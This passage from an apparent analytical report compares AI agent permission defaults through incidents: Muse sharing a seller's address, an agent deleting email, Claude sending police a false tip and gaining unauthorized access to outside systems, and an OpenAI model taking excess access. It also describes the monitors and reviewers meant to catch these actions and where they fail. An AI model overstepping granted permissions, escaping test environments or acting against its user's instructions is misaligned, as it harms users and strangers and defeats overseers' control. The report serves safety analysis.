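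Read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer than any of these. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need the ability to delete anything. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted email even if it forgot the instruction.

There is no clear evidence that OpenClaw's developers changed anything because of this case, and their April release loosened the default.

### Muse and a home address

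Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's assistant Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" in Robb's name. Robb didn't know about any of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting.

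In this case a prompt did appear. When Robb asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", expecting another prompt before Muse accepted an offer. But the approval let Muse answer all his future Marketplace messages using the information he had given it, including his address.

Muse's design explains why no second prompt followed. According to SiliconANGLE, a component called the Sentinel checks each action that affects the outside world and asks the user for approval only if no existing permission covers the action. The agent can't override the Sentinel. The Sentinel therefore probably worked as Meta intended, but one click had allowed the agent to negotiate a price, give out an address and invite a stranger to Robb's home.

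Muse later told Robb that it had wrongly combined two separate permissions, one to use his address as the pickup location and one to send replies automatically. This explanation comes from the model itself, but it fits the other evidence.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says users can decide whether Muse may only read email or also send it. Meta could offer a similarly narrow permission for Marketplace, letting Muse answer questions about a keyboard but not accept an offer or share an address.

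ChatGPT's default for Apple Messages would have given Robb a better chance to stop the message, because it requires the user to approve both the text and the recipient. With Claude in auto mode, the reviewer would often decide instead. It might have allowed the message, since Robb had supplied the address for this sale.

Meta told Robb that it would make the two options clearer. This may help new users, but it doesn't address the failure of Robb's later instruction. He told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and Muse gave the address to five people. The instruction apparently hadn't narrowed the permission he had already granted. Changing Muse's access or disconnecting a service, which Meta says people can do at any time, would be more reliable.

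### Incidents in laboratories' own tests

AI companies have also disclosed incidents from their own tests and internal work. Most of these are weak evidence about product defaults, because the models ran under different controls, often with nobody present to approve actions.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and police didn't investigate it.

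It's hard to say whether a product's default would have prevented this. ChatGPT's cloud browser would have asked before opening the site, but many users would approve a visit to a police site. It would have asked again only if it recognized the tip as hard to reverse. Claude's browser extension must ask before entering potentially sensitive information, but that rule might not have applied because the model in this incident left the name and contact fields empty.

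Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases where Claude ran commands on an outside server or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in all these cases.

In one incident, Claude obtained a state agency's data without paying the required fee while working on a researcher's statistics project. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic staff using Claude Code, so auto mode's reviewer may have missed this. But it isn't clear whether the researcher was using Claude Code or had left auto mode on.

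In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It also built a tool that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. This is weak evidence that the tool would block future incidents, because Anthropic already knew what it had to catch.

Four earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in released versions, which is normal for such tests.

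Anthropic has since added an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, normally lets the agent try another approach. Ending the task makes more sense when the attempt suggests that something has gone badly wrong.

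In a milder case, an internal OpenAI model sometimes took more access than it needed. OpenAI added safeguards and replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The new safeguards caught significantly more of the unwanted actions. The actions they missed included starting a second coding session with unnecessary permissions. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against a similar action. OpenAI rated the failures the safeguards missed as low in severity and restored limited access to the model.

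The table compares the three product incidents with two of Anthropic's test incidents.

| | Replit | OpenClaw | Muse | False police tip | Access to outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the product on general release?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a test | No, a test |
| **Which setting was in force?** | Unclear | Unclear | "Allow Always" | Test instructions | Test instructions |
| **Did a prompt appear?** | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, during setup | Apparently not | Apparently not |
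| **Did a person approve the action?** | No | No | Only in general terms | No | No |
| **Was a safeguard off?** | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently not | Unclear | Yes |
| **Would another default have stopped it?** | Probably | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear | Not comparable |
| **What did the company change?** | Separated databases, added a planning mode | No clear response | Promised clearer options | Cut internet access in tests | Added an automatic block |

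### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Auto mode worked as a safeguard inside Anthropic when it blocked three actions, including an attempt to kill processes across a computing cluster. After each block, Claude either found a safer way to continue or asked the user.

These examples show what kinds of mistakes the reviewer can catch, but comparing them with the three product incidents does not establish that auto mode is safer than the defaults in Replit, OpenClaw or Muse.

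Nobody can observe what would have happened without the block. The user might have refused the same action at an approval prompt, or the cluster might have rejected the command. But people can see what the agent did in the cases of the deleted emails and the shared address.

Anthropic can look through the actions its reviewer blocked and publicize the most impressive, while journalists usually hear about an agent only after something has gone wrong. Replit may have prevented many deletions that nobody wrote about, and Anthropic found in its own tests that its reviewer misses some dangerous actions.

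A fair comparison would take a random sample of sessions under each default and count the harm in all of them. Anthropic compared flagged sessions instead.

### Why incidents can't rank the defaults

An incident count means little without a session count. A product that causes serious harm in one of every million sessions would have about ten incidents in 10 million sessions, while a more dangerous product that causes it in one of every 50,000 would have only about two in 100,000. Muse had 3 million downloads within days of its release, so even a rare problem would probably have appeared quickly.

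Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases like the four in its security tests and found no others as serious. These figures don't give a useful failure rate, because a huge number of the transcripts came from tests with no internet access, where such an incident couldn't happen. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four.

Reporting is uneven. Lemkin, Yue and Robb all posted about what happened on social media, and all three had jobs that made their stories interesting to journalists. Somebody with no following who loses 200 emails may tell only a few friends. Visible damage is also easier to report than a leak, since a user may never learn that an agent has sent a password to a stranger. This could explain why none of the three product incidents involved an attacker. None involved a Chinese product either, but that could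 just reflect which incidents English-language media cover.

Companies sometimes take months to discover or disclose a problem. Anthropic found the false police tip on September 28, more than two months after Claude sent it. According to Bot Mutiny, Gemini entered three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The White House has since ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Those reports could make the record more complete, but a user's deleted inbox may not count as a security incident.

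Published records can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, lists the loss of Lemkin's data as permanent, although he got it back. Counting permanent losses from such entries would overstate the harm.

The missing settings are the biggest problem for a study of defaults. If Yue had turned approvals off, her case would show the danger of a bypass mode. If she had kept the default settings, it would be evidence against OpenClaw's default in February 2026, though not against the current one. A useful incident report would therefore give the product's version, the permission mode, any saved allow rules, whether a sandbox was on, and exactly what the user saw and approved before the agent acted.
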